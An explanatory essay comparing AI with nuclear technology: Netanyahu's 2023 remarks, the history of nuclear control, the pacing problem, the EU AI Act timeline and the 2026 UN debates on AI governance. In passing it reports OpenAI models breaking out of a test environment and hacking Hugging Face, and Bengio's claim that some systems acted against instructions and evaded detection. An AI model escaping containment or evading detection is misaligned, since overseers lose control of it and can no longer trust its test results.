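# Comparing advanced AI with nuclear technology: whether governance can keep pace, and which nuclear controls could transfer

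## What Netanyahu said, and how nuclear technology came to be governed

On 18 September 2023 Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, held two livestreamed conversations about artificial intelligence at Tesla's factory in Fremont, California. He spoke first with Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and owner of the social network X. Max Tegmark and Greg Brockman then joined them for a panel. Tegmark does AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of AI. Brockman was president of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Late in the panel Netanyahu compared AI with nuclear technology in the Stone Age. Many people have compared the two technologies, usually while debating whether governments can control AI with measures like the inspections, export controls, treaties and licences they have applied to nuclear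 technology since 1945.

Rev's *AI Safety Panel* (2023), a transcript of the event, gives Netanyahu's remark as "This is having nuclear technology in the stone age," followed by "What do you do with it?" Daniel's *Benjamin Netanyahu fears AI could ‘cannibalize’ more jobs than it creates* (2023), a Fortune article, adds "like" to the first sentence, and people usually quote that version. Netanyahu went on to say that AI is developing faster than the measures needed to get the most out of it and limit its risks. That sentence is garbled in the transcript and clearer in the article, but there is little doubt about its meaning, because he had just said that "we're sort of lagging behind in our social and political development." He may have taken the Stone Age image from Tegmark, who had said on stage more than twenty minutes earlier that the effort to prove software safe was still in the Stone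 Age.

The livestreamed panel took place on Monday, 18 September, though Daniel put it on a Sunday. i24NEWS's *In 1-on-1 with Musk, Israel’s Netanyahu talks ‘blessings, curses’ of AI revolution* put the livestream on a Monday. Fortune (2023) itself ran a news report on 18 September that placed the event on that day, and Berman (2023), in *Netanyahu and Musk meet, hold live talk on X about artificial intelligence*, gave the same date.

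Netanyahu claimed that AI has reached modern societies before the institutions it needs, much as a reactor or a bomb would have reached people in the Stone Age, who had no states, laboratories or inspectors. Scholars of regulation call such a gap the pacing problem. Whether AI really shows one depends on evidence, and he offered none. The comparison also exaggerates. Others on the stage in effect thought so too, since they believed governments need to copy institutions that already exist in other fields. When Netanyahu asked who would write safety standards for AI, Tegmark answered that Israel and the United States had already solved that problem for medicines, where scientists judge a new drug before anyone may sell it. Musk wanted an AI agency modelled on the American regulators for food, drugs and aircraft.

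Netanyahu compared AI to nuclear technology, not to nuclear weapons alone. The term includes power stations and cancer treatment as well as warheads, and he spoke of benefits and risks together. Some coverage missed this. Jaffe-Hoffman (2023), in *Did Benjamin Netanyahu turn AI into a nuclear weapon?*, interpreted his speech to the United Nations that week as saying that AI, like any weapon, calls for caution.

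### Deterrence, tracing and jobs

Netanyahu talked about nuclear weapons earlier that day, in his conversation with Musk, and was more specific there than in the Stone Age line. Rev's *Elon Musk and Benjamin Netanyahu Talk AI and Anti-Semitism* (2023) records him sorting the world into three groups, each with its own kind of control. Like-minded states could agree on a code of ethics and conduct, which he thought fairly easy, since they already do something similar in civil aviation. For rival powers, he looked to the nuclear precedent. He rejected the view that treaties had controlled nuclear weapons ("that's not what controlled nuclear weapons") and credited 75 years of nuclear peace to mutually assured destruction, the expectation that any nuclear attack would bring a devastating reply. The AI counterpart would be "mutually assured chaos", in which one power strikes, the other responds,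 and events run out of control until everybody loses. Fear of that outcome, he suggested, might lead the great powers to accept a code of conduct.

This position is unusual for someone whose comparison others cite to argue for new rules. Israel itself has never joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, and it neither confirms nor denies having them.

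Netanyahu thought the remaining group of rogue states, crime syndicates, "runaway corporations" and even lone individuals would be the hardest to control. i24NEWS reported that he offered nuclear deterrence as a model for keeping anti-democratic states, above all Iran, from breaking the rules. In the transcript, however, he applied deterrence to the established powers and asked "Could we trace that? Could we control that?" about the rogue actors.

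Musk thought superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, could be detected because it would run in enormous data centres. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts of electricity gives off 100 megawatts of heat, he said, and an infrared camera in space would pick it up. Netanyahu compared this with nuclear weapons. A weapons programme needs only a small roomful of scientists to design the device, but it also needs a uranium enrichment plant, which is large enough to trace. Much of the effort to keep Iran from a weapon relies on that fact. If AI also depends on something large and visible, he reasoned, then only a small number of actors can build the most powerful systems, and regulation has a chance. Musk limited his claim to the most advanced systems. He described AI as a spectrum that starts with programs for managing a calendar, which could not be detected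 from space.

On the panel, Netanyahu spent more time on economics than on weapons. He asked Brockman whether AI would create more jobs than it destroyed, as earlier technological revolutions had, and Brockman replied that this was "far from obvious." If AI does not, Netanyahu said, governments will have to restructure their economic policies to give people without work a decent living. He called himself a free-market man and seemed uneasy with this conclusion. He was also uneasy about monopoly. The investor Peter Thiel had told him that the technology business was all advantages of scale, and Netanyahu answered that a government has to stop the process somewhere or lose competition. AI requires rare talent and huge amounts of data and computing power, and a few countries hold most of all three. Earlier Israeli inventions such as drip irrigation had spread to everyone, he said, but AI might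 widen the gap between haves and have-nots and so destabilise the world.

The nuclear comparison is weak on jobs. Reactors and bombs never threatened to put much of the workforce out of work, but AI may, because it is a general-purpose technology, used across the whole economy like electricity. The gap between haves and have-nots is a more familiar nuclear problem, because the NPT divides its members into five recognised nuclear-weapon states and everyone else.

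### The warning and the race

Six minutes after the Stone Age remark, the panel discussed slowing AI down. Tegmark had signed an open letter that year calling for a pause in the riskiest AI work, and he wanted companies to prove powerful systems safe before releasing them. Netanyahu dismissed the pause, saying "we ain't going to get it." He doubted that anyone could even slow AI, and concluded that "the only thing you can do is just accelerate our own efforts." He still wanted international rules, but acceleration came first in his answer and he put no condition on it. Under his proposal, like-minded states would first agree among themselves which standards to adopt and which secrets to keep, then approach the other powers on the basis of self-interest.

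He repeated the warning at the United Nations General Assembly four days later, on 22 September. Digital Watch's *Imagine world of AI* reproduces the text, in which he said that humanity had needed centuries to adapt to the agricultural revolution and decades to adapt to the industrial one, but might have only a few years to adapt to AI. He warned of disrupted democracy, lost jobs, AI-driven wars on an unimaginable scale and, beyond those, machines that teach themselves and end up controlling people. UN News' *Israel on the cusp of historic peace with Saudi Arabia* highlighted his appeal to the leading nations to deal with the dangers quickly and together, however much they compete. He proposed no treaty, agency or inspection scheme for doing so. He also predicted that a handful of nations would lead the development of AI, and counted Israel among them.

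In June 2023, after a phone call with Musk, Netanyahu had already announced the start of "a new era for humanity" and a team to draw up a national AI policy, as i24NEWS reported in *Israel’s PM Netanyahu hails dawn of AI-era after call with Elon Musk*. In September, the month of the Fremont panel, he told his cabinet that Israel should become third in the world in AI. By the end of 2025, he was speaking to Musk again, this time about how he meant to "catapult Israel forward," according to The Jerusalem Post.

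The government approved a national AI programme in June 2026, and Netanyahu launched it on 9 August alongside Erez Eskel, the reserve brigadier general who heads Israel's National AI Directorate. The programme aimed to make the country a "global superpower" in AI and to enrich its economy. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel launches national AI program, Benjamin Netanyahu vows to become global superpower*, Eskel promised a national quantum computer and computing infrastructure that few countries have. In 2023 Netanyahu had cited the few years available as a reason for nations to act together on the dangers of AI. At the launch he again stressed the speed of change, but as a reason for Israel to compete. Israel National News reported him saying that the window of opportunity was very short, that countries that did not move fast would be left behind, and that Israel wanted "to be in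 the number one place."

In September 2026 Netanyahu set a five-year deadline for Israel to become the third AI power, after the United States and China. *内塔尼亚胡：5年内，追上中美* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper 环球时报 (Global Times), adds that he put an entrepreneur in charge of the programme's business side. Netanyahu may not be in office to carry out the plan. In early December the opposition leader Gadi Eisenkot told Israel's president that he had formed a government, which would unseat Netanyahu if parliament approved it, according to CBS News' *Israeli opposition leader Gadi Eisenkot tells president he has formed a new government*.

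Netanyahu has both warned about AI and pushed to build it, sometimes within the same few minutes. These positions are consistent if, as he assumes, nobody can stop the technology. A country that cannot prevent a dangerous technology may still prefer having it to facing others who do. But every government can reason this way, and each one that does makes the technology harder for the rest to stop. Any scheme of control, nuclear or otherwise, has to give such governments a reason to hold back.

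### How the two technologies work

Nuclear technology relies on fission, in which a neutron strikes the nucleus of a uranium-235 atom and splits it in two. Each split releases about fifty million times the energy that a carbon atom gives off when it burns, along with two or three more neutrons. If on average one of these neutrons splits another nucleus, the chain reaction sustains itself, and a reactor keeps it at that level. In a bomb the average is well above one, so the number of splits multiplies and the energy is released in about a millionth of a second. Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, typically by spinning uranium gas through a long series of centrifuges that separate the slightly heavier atoms from the lighter ones. Most power stations use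 uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, while weapons designers want about 90 percent. The same kind of plant can produce both, and enriching uranium to 4 percent takes well over half of the separating work needed to make it weapons-grade. The other route to a bomb is plutonium, which barely exists in nature. Inside a running reactor, some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium-239, which chemists can extract from the used fuel in a process called reprocessing. The Hiroshima bomb used enriched uranium and the Nagasaki bomb used plutonium. Both are known as fissile material, and both are dual-use, meaning they have civilian and military purposes.

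Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the work of building them. Such a model is a very large set of numbers, the weights, which determine how the program turns an input into an output. At the start they are random. Developers feed the model text cut into short pieces called tokens and have it predict each next token; an algorithm measures the error and nudges every weight in the direction that would have made it smaller. After trillions of repetitions the model predicts well, and developers train it further on human judgements and on tasks with checkable answers, such as programming. All this runs on specialised chips, thousands of them linked together in data centres. The computing power involved, or compute, is counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP), and a common rule of thumb for the first stage of training is

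operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens.

Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens of text would thus take about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would need about seventeen days, and frontier models take considerably more. At two bytes per weight, the trained model takes up only 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on a handful of chips without repeating the training.

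### Dates in the governance of nuclear technology

- 1938: Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, found barium in uranium that they had bombarded with neutrons, the first chemical evidence of fission.
- 1945: The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August.
- 1946: The American delegate Bernard Baruch presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations on 14 June, proposing an international authority to own or manage all potentially dangerous atomic activities.
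- 1953: President Dwight Eisenhower gave his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations on 8 December and proposed an international agency for peaceful nuclear energy.
- 1957: The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) came into being on 29 July, with the task of promoting peaceful nuclear energy and checking that states do not divert it to weapons.
- 1968: The NPT opened for signature on 1 July.
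- 1970: The NPT entered into force on 5 March.
- 1997: The IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol on 15 May, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors wider access to information and sites in the states that adopt it.

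## Does AI development outpace governance?

Most people who repeat Netanyahu's claim that AI is outpacing its rules offer no more evidence than he did. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) states it as background: AI systems "are advancing faster than regulators can keep up." Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026), a republished UN report, has almost the same line. The claim may well be right, but it combines three separate problems, and faster lawmaking would help with only the first: law changes more slowly than AI capability, regulators know less about AI than its developers do, and any company or country that waits is put at a competitive disadvantage.

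### Three ways to fall behind

Developers release new AI models every few months, while a statute needs drafting, consultation and votes, then usually a period for companies to prepare. A treaty also needs ratification by each state that joins it. The Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, saw "a certain irony" in the UN Security Council's AI debate of September 2025, because many of the UN's procedures date from the era of telegrams. The gap could widen, because AI may speed up its own development and lawmaking is unlikely to speed up in the same way. In *Built for broad benefit* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expect AI that does AI research to determine the pace of progress within a few years. They think AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028.

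Governments know less about frontier AI than the companies developing it, which was not true of the first nuclear weapons, because governments built those. Outsiders therefore depend heavily on what AI developers choose to tell them. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a closed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where programmers share AI models (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). Two years earlier, Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, had complained in a statement for The Elders, a group of former leaders, that private companies make a disproportionate share of decisions about AI. Inspectors or compulsory reporting could narrow this gap in knowledge even if lawmaking stayed as slow as it is. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked for independent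 evaluators to get complete access to the leading labs.

Competition is harder to fix. Semafor reported that Amodei and the head of Google DeepMind both said in 2026 that a slower pace would be safer but that they could not slow down alone. If two companies would each rather have both slow down than both race, but each would do best by racing while the other slows, they face what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and both end up worse off than if both had slowed down. If each company would slow down once it was sure the other would too, the problem is milder, because a reliable way of checking on each other would solve it.

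In a July 2026 statement called "Pacing the Frontier," more than 1,200 people at the leading AI labs, including Dario Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman has denied that his company is stuck in a race. "We have unilaterally slowed down in the past," he told the UN Security Council in September, and he promised to do so again. But ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both released new models in the week before he spoke, after calling for a slower pace. The releases suggest that neither company wants to be the first to slow down, though they don't prove that either would ignore a danger it had found.

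### Older forms of the worry

In 1922 the American sociologist William Ogburn named the delay between a change in technology and the changes it requires in customs and laws "cultural lag". One of his examples was industrial accidents. American factories had been injuring large numbers of workers since about 1870, but states did not pass laws to compensate them until around 1910.

General Omar Bradley, then chief of staff of the US Army, applied a moral version of this to the atomic bomb. "Ours is a world of nuclear giants and ethical infants," he said in a speech in Boston in November 1948. The United States was then the only country with the bomb; the Soviet Union tested one the following August. Bradley thought people had learned more about killing than about living, a problem no regulator could fix, however quick. Netanyahu's remark about lagging social and political development is similar,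 although Netanyahu went on to ask for something more practical.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the best-known account of this problem, called Collingridge's dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that early in a technology's life, governments could still control it but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, industries and habits have formed around the technology, and controlling it is expensive and slow. As an example of this early ignorance, he cited a British royal commission on the motor car in the early 1900s, which considered dust from unsurfaced roads the most serious problem. Even a fast regulator at that time would not have written rules about suburban sprawl or exhaust fumes.

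The dilemma is that a government that acts earlier has more control but less knowledge, so acting earlier is not necessarily better. Collingridge advised accepting that early decisions will often be wrong and preferring those that are easy to reverse.

Legal scholars working on the pacing problem took up the narrower question of speed. The standard collection is *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), edited by Gary Marchant, Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert. In it, Marchant identifies two causes of the gap. Lawmakers write statutes for existing technology as though it would not change, and legislatures, agencies and courts have themselves become slower. The second cause has nothing to do with technology, so a deadlocked legislature would fall behind even if technology were changing slowly.

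### How late nuclear governance was

Nuclear technology is a strange model for timely governance. The IAEA was founded just under 12 years after the bombing of Hiroshima, and the NPT entered into force about 25 years after it. Hans Kristensen and Robert Norris, in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* (2013), estimated how many weapons the nuclear powers built in the meantime.

| | Years since Hiroshima | Nuclear weapons in the world | States that had tested one |
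|---|---|---|---|
| End of 1945 | 0 | a handful | 1 |
| IAEA founded, 1957 | 12 | about 6,200 | 3 |
| NPT in force, 1970 | 25 | about 38,000 | 5 |

The weapons also became far more powerful. The Hiroshima bomb exploded with the force of about 15,000 tonnes of TNT. In March 1954, more than three years before the IAEA existed, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb a thousand times as strong.

The table shows how much the nuclear powers had built by the time any international system of control existed. It doesn't show that an earlier treaty of the same kind would have kept the numbers down, because neither the IAEA nor the NPT capped the arsenals of states that already had nuclear weapons. Those arsenals kept growing, to more than 60,000 weapons in the mid-1980s.

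Competition between the United States and the Soviet Union was the main cause of the delay in nuclear controls. The two countries could not agree on terms, and neither would hold back while the other might be arming. Slow procedure and ignorance, the other two problems that people now see in AI, mattered less. The US Congress passed its first Atomic Energy Act within a year of Hiroshima, and the UN General Assembly acted even sooner, setting up a commission on atomic energy in its first resolution in January 1946. The governments concerned also had the expertise they needed, since they employed the scientists who had built the bomb.

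New AI institutions may not be effective just because they were set up quickly. In 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel to assess AI and a regular Global Dialogue on its governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. This was a fairly prompt response, since most people first noticed the technology when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. But the UN Atomic Energy Commission was also set up promptly, in 1946, and it failed to bring atomic energy under international control.

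### How far behind AI rules start

The European Union's AI Act is the most ambitious AI law so far, and its timeline is a fair test of how quickly a willing legislature can move. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. It entered into force 39 months later, in August 2024, with most of its rules due to start later, in stages. The rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a postponement, largely because the technical standards companies needed were not ready, and these rules are now due in December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts and toys, the date is August 2028.

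Expressing a number of months as a gap in AI capability requires a measure of how fast AI is improving. Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into a single scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch set the scale by assigning 130 points to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025. The calculations below assume that the best score rises by 14 points a year, somewhat slower than the rise between those two models.

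Now take a law whose measures start 18 months after it passes. At 14 points a year,

14 × 18/12 = 21 points.

When the law's measures take effect, the strongest models score about 21 points higher than the strongest models lawmakers could have examined when they voted, slightly more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The same calculation for the AI Act, counting from its entry into force in August 2024, gives the following results.

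| Part of the EU AI Act | Starts | Months | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses | February 2025 | 6 | 7 |
| Duties for makers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | 12 | 14 |
| High-risk uses, original date | August 2026 | 24 | 28 |
| High-risk uses, postponed date | December 2027 | 40 | 47 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, postponed date | August 2028 | 48 | 56 |

The last two rows assume that progress will continue at the same pace, which is not certain. The table also leaves out the time spent negotiating laws. If a new law took as long to negotiate as the AI Act did, and progress continued at the same pace, the models its drafters had in mind at the start would be about 46 points further behind.

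The gap in points matters for rules that depend on what a model can do, such as a list of required safety tests, but it does not weaken every protection. The Act bans governments and companies from scoring people on their social behaviour and then treating them badly because of the score, and that ban works equally well however capable the software is. The index also does not measure danger. It averages over many skills, so a model could gain 14 points by getting better at mathematics without getting any better at helping someone make a weapon.

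AI law arrived in fewer years than international control of nuclear technology did. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began two years and eight months after the release of ChatGPT. But the Act binds only companies that do business in the European Union, and AI still has no international body with inspectors. If governments took twelve years to create one, as they did with the IAEA, it would open in late 2034, counting from ChatGPT's release. If capability scores kept rising by 14 points a year, they would gain 168 points in that time, more than GPT-5's entire score. That pace may not hold for twelve years, but progress would have to slow enormously before the nuclear timetable looked safe for AI.

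So Netanyahu's claim holds for rules that depend on capability, especially international ones, but is weaker for rules about particular uses, which existing institutions can enforce.

### The calls of 2026 and the American refusal

AI developers have made some of the most prominent calls for governance to catch up. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) reported that in May 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the company would support a global governance body led by the United States with China as a member. On 8 June Altman and Pachocki said such an organisation might coordinate the leading AI efforts to reduce catastrophic risk. One of its goals would be to let the world slow frontier development "when needed" so that safety work and society's defences could keep up. One reason they gave for it was competition, because commercial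 and national incentives "are hard to escape."

In July Altman named aviation safety rules, international financial standards and the IAEA as models for the plan. SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that the IAEA had policed civilian nuclear energy even while the United States and the Soviet Union built up their arsenals. Altman found this encouraging because it shows that rivals can govern a dangerous technology together. It can also be read as a warning, since the agency did nothing to stop the arms race.

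Academics and UN officials wanted much the same from governments but trusted the companies less. In *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, Chesterman and Hall (2026) called for an international AI agency because the technology is too important to leave to a handful of companies or powerful states. AFP's *AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity', says UN rights chief* (2026) reported that Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, told the Human Rights Council in September that "delay only benefits the massive tech companies, their owners and enablers." A week later, in an open letter covered by Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026), he called voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient." His view of delay does not easily explain why some of those companies were asking for rules. However, a leading developer can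 gain from standards that newcomers would find costly to meet. Altman was evidently aware of this suspicion, since he said that standards should not lock in the incumbents.

Robinson returned to the subject on 17 September in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, written with Ahmet Üzümcü, who led the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons from 2010 to 2018 (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026). They wrote that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. The nuclear record supports their view that such governance is possible, but it is discouraging about whether it can be achieved in time.

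In his speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September, President Trump said the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Kovac, 2026, *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*). He likened people who warn about AI to those who warn about climate change, and said that whoever masters the technology first wins. He also wanted to call all AI "super intelligence", whatever its ability. Earlier that day, UN secretary-general António Guterres had taken the opposite view. He said that even during the Cold War, rival powers recognised that they had to manage a shared threat to their existence, and that AI demands the same. The South Korean news report *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다* (정, 2026) covers both speeches.

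On 23 September Altman and Amodei briefed the Security Council. France had convened the meeting, the Council's first specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). Altman said that no level of catastrophic risk is acceptable, whether 10 percent or 0.1 percent, and that companies should not train models without a strong case that those models will stay under human control. He asked for common standards for testing capabilities and assessing risks, quick reporting of incidents, and secure channels for sharing warnings. Amodei first called for narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted ways for states to assess what frontier models can do (Xinhua, 2026, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier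 AI*). Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist who co-chairs the UN's new panel, asked for a common definition of an AI incident.

Most of these requests deal with the knowledge gap. Incident reports and shared tests would give governments information that developers already have, without requiring new powers to stop anyone. Jean-Noël Barrot, France's foreign minister, went further and said that the speed at which developers build AI capability must match people's ability to understand, evaluate and control the risks (尚 and 谭, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*). Few governments have stated the pacing problem so plainly as a rule of conduct, though he did not explain who would enforce it.

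*Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied for the United States that worries about control are no reason to pause AI or "to constrain it with new global governance structure." Russia's representative also wanted each state to decide on its own controls. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, disagreed, telling the Council that the companies were saying that preventing disaster could not be left to them, and "we cannot ignore them because they are right." He promised to make the control of AI central to the G20's discussions when Britain chairs that group of large economies in 2027.

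Trump ruled out a global body with authority over American developers, but not all oversight or cooperation. He said that the Justice Department would watch AI closely and that the United States would lead the field safely and responsibly, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). His government was also exploring an AI hotline with China, according to Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*. Washington and Moscow set up their own hotline in 1963, a few months after coming close to war over Cuba and before they had any treaty limiting their arsenals. China has not accepted binding rules either. When the leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries called for binding safety measures ahead of the General Assembly, the United States and China declined to support them, Roytburg reports. Those countries could still bind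 themselves, but the leading developers are American and Chinese, so their agreement would leave out most of the companies it was meant to govern.

OpenAI seems to have tailored its request to these politics. On 21 September, the day before Trump spoke, it called for the United States to lead an international effort on technical standards for frontier AI. Reuters' *OpenAI Calls For US To Take Lead in Global Efforts* (2026) explains that these would cover recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human help. Trump might accept standards written under American leadership, even though he would never accept a new UN agency.

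### Would earlier rules be better?

Some people who accept that rules lag still don't want them sooner, because early rules may target the wrong problem, as Collingridge's royal commission would have done with dust. The EU's AI Act nearly did this. The Commission's 2021 proposal classified AI by its use and had no specific rules for general-purpose models, which have no single use. After ChatGPT appeared, lawmakers had to add a chapter on these models during negotiations. The law presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. Developers soon found that they could get much better answers by letting a finished model work longer on each question, but the threshold doesn't count the compute this takes.

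Nuclear law had a similar false start. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 assumed that secrecy would preserve the American monopoly on the bomb, so it reserved fissile material for the government and stopped nearly all sharing of nuclear knowledge, even with Britain. The Soviet Union had the bomb in three years and Britain in six. In 1954 Congress rewrote the act and let private companies own reactors under licence.

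Both examples are stronger evidence against rigid rules than against early ones. Congress could correct its mistake, and the AI Act lets the Commission adjust the compute threshold without a new law. Waiting also makes a technology harder to control, because people invest in it and form habits around it. By June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had both filed to sell shares to the public. Once they have outside shareholders, a government that wants to slow them down will face opposition from pension funds as well as from the companies.

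Trump's reliance on the Justice Department points to a different objection, that existing law already covers much of what people do with AI. Laws against fraud and discrimination still apply when someone uses a chatbot to write a fraudulent letter or an employer discriminates through software. Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian legal scholar, argued in *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007) that a new technology creates only a few kinds of legal problems: some conduct needs a new rule, and existing rules may become unclear, cover too much or too little, or become obsolete. Where none of these problems arises, the law has not fallen behind, which is a good reason to doubt sweeping claims that AI outpaces governance.

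Existing law is less reassuring for frontier AI. Hacking laws generally punish people who meant to break in, and it is far from obvious who meant to when OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. Courts also act mostly after the harm, which is little use if the harm is as large as Altman and Amodei fear. Poisoning a river or blowing up a city was already illegal in 1945, but governments still wrote special rules for nuclear technology because no court could repair such damage.

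The best answer to the pacing problem may be to tie rules to measured capability instead of a date or a type of software. A law could require a developer to restrict access to a model once it passes a set threshold on a test of how much it helps a novice make a biological weapon. The rule would apply whenever a model reached that threshold, whether in six months or six years, so the 21-point gap would have little effect on it. OpenAI has endorsed the general idea and says it will advocate international approaches to measuring capabilities and to "determining when and how development should slow or stop." SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI chief scientist argues for AI research slowdown* (2026) reported that Pachocki wanted voluntary slowdowns to become "commonplace" until the industry has safety standards.

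However, a trigger depends on the quality of its test, and someone has to keep writing harder tests as models improve. Part of the lag therefore moves from updating the law to updating the tests. Developers know the most about their models and would have an interest in staying below the threshold. The models' own behavior may also make test results unreliable. Bengio told the Security Council that some systems have acted against instructions and tried to evade detection.

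A trigger in one country's law also does not remove competitive pressure, because a company that stops at the threshold falls behind a foreign rival that faces none. Amodei's proposal that states should be able to assess one another's frontier models is meant to address this problem. It would require the United States and China to let outsiders examine their models.

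## What the nuclear comparison can and cannot prove

Altman, Guterres and Robinson all cited the nuclear record in 2026 as grounds for thinking that governments can control AI. Nuclear weapons have "won out" over dozens of rival comparisons for AI, according to Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*. People who make the comparison usually want to show that a control which worked for one technology would work for the other, and for that they need an argument by analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the usual form, which in this case comes to:

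1. Nuclear technology and AI share a property P.
2. Nuclear technology also has a property Q.
3. Therefore AI has Q as well, or something like it.

Such an argument can be worthless even when both premises are true. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid thought it reasonable to suppose that the other planets might have living inhabitants because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis. But turning on an axis does not give a planet life. In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse therefore required a causal connection between P and Q in the familiar case. Paul Bartha later accepted other clear connections, such as a mathematical proof, as long as no difference in the new case would break the connection.

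Hesse's rule is a little too strict for science. Benjamin Franklin had no known cause to rely on when he predicted that metal points would attract lightning. He had only a list of twelve similarities between lightning and the electricity in his laboratory. But a government that copies a nuclear control wants the same effect again, so it has to know what caused the effect the first time.

Even a real causal connection in one domain may not hold in another. Norton (2011), in *Analogy*, gives the example of light. Sound and water waves travel through a medium, so nineteenth-century physicists who knew that light is a wave inferred that it must travel through one too, the ether. Physicists gave up the ether after Einstein's theory of relativity. They could not have discovered the mistake by studying sound, just as we cannot show that a control will work for AI by studying nuclear history.

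### Danger and scarcity

One argument is that nuclear weapons and AI could both kill millions, so both need a world agency. Few people put it that bluntly, but *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) comes close, describing both as dual-use technologies with global reach and catastrophic potential that no nation can govern alone. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the NPT and the IAEA one of the clearest precedents for AI, for much the same reason.

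The danger of nuclear weapons was plain in 1945, but the IAEA opened only in 1957. Klyman and Piliero (2024) point out in *AI and the A-bomb* that biological weapons could also kill millions, yet the treaty that bans them has no inspection agency. So danger alone does not produce an agency. Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, thinks it too simple to say that the shock of Hiroshima persuaded leaders to stop the bomb from spreading. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, she notes that several of the people involved believed they could not stop it. Eisenhower had other motives for proposing the agency. He wanted to make nuclear technology acceptable despite its risks, draw attention away from its military side and shape the new world order.

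Although the danger of AI is a good reason to want an international agency, it is weak evidence that governments will create one. Anyone who proposes an agency has to explain what besides fear would make governments join. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) finds no political appetite for anything as elaborate as the IAEA, and notes that the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024, did not mention an agency.

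The argument from scarcity is better than the argument from danger. It holds that governments can ration both nuclear weapons and frontier AI because each needs a scarce input. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, so no one can build one without that material. For AI the scarce input would be advanced chips, and experts disagree about whether their makers can really deny them to anyone. The argument could also fail for AI because developers can copy a trained model like any other file, while every new bomb needs more fissile material. Rationing chips would therefore limit who can train a frontier model more than who can run a stolen one. But evidence about chips and weights can settle how far the scarcity argument holds, whereas evidence of AI's danger, however strong, would not show that an agency will follow.

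### How researchers have used the comparison

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University reviewed 43 works from the academic literature comparing AI with nuclear technology. She searched two journal databases, a preprint archive and the web for English-language works that combined AI with terms such as "arms control", "IAEA" and "atoms for peace", then checked the reference lists of the works she selected. Each work had to be mainly about the risks or governance of AI and draw explicitly on nuclear history, theory or institutions. She excluded works that did not examine a nuclear case or theory closely enough, works that made no recommendations, and proposals to extend existing treaties to cover AI weapons.

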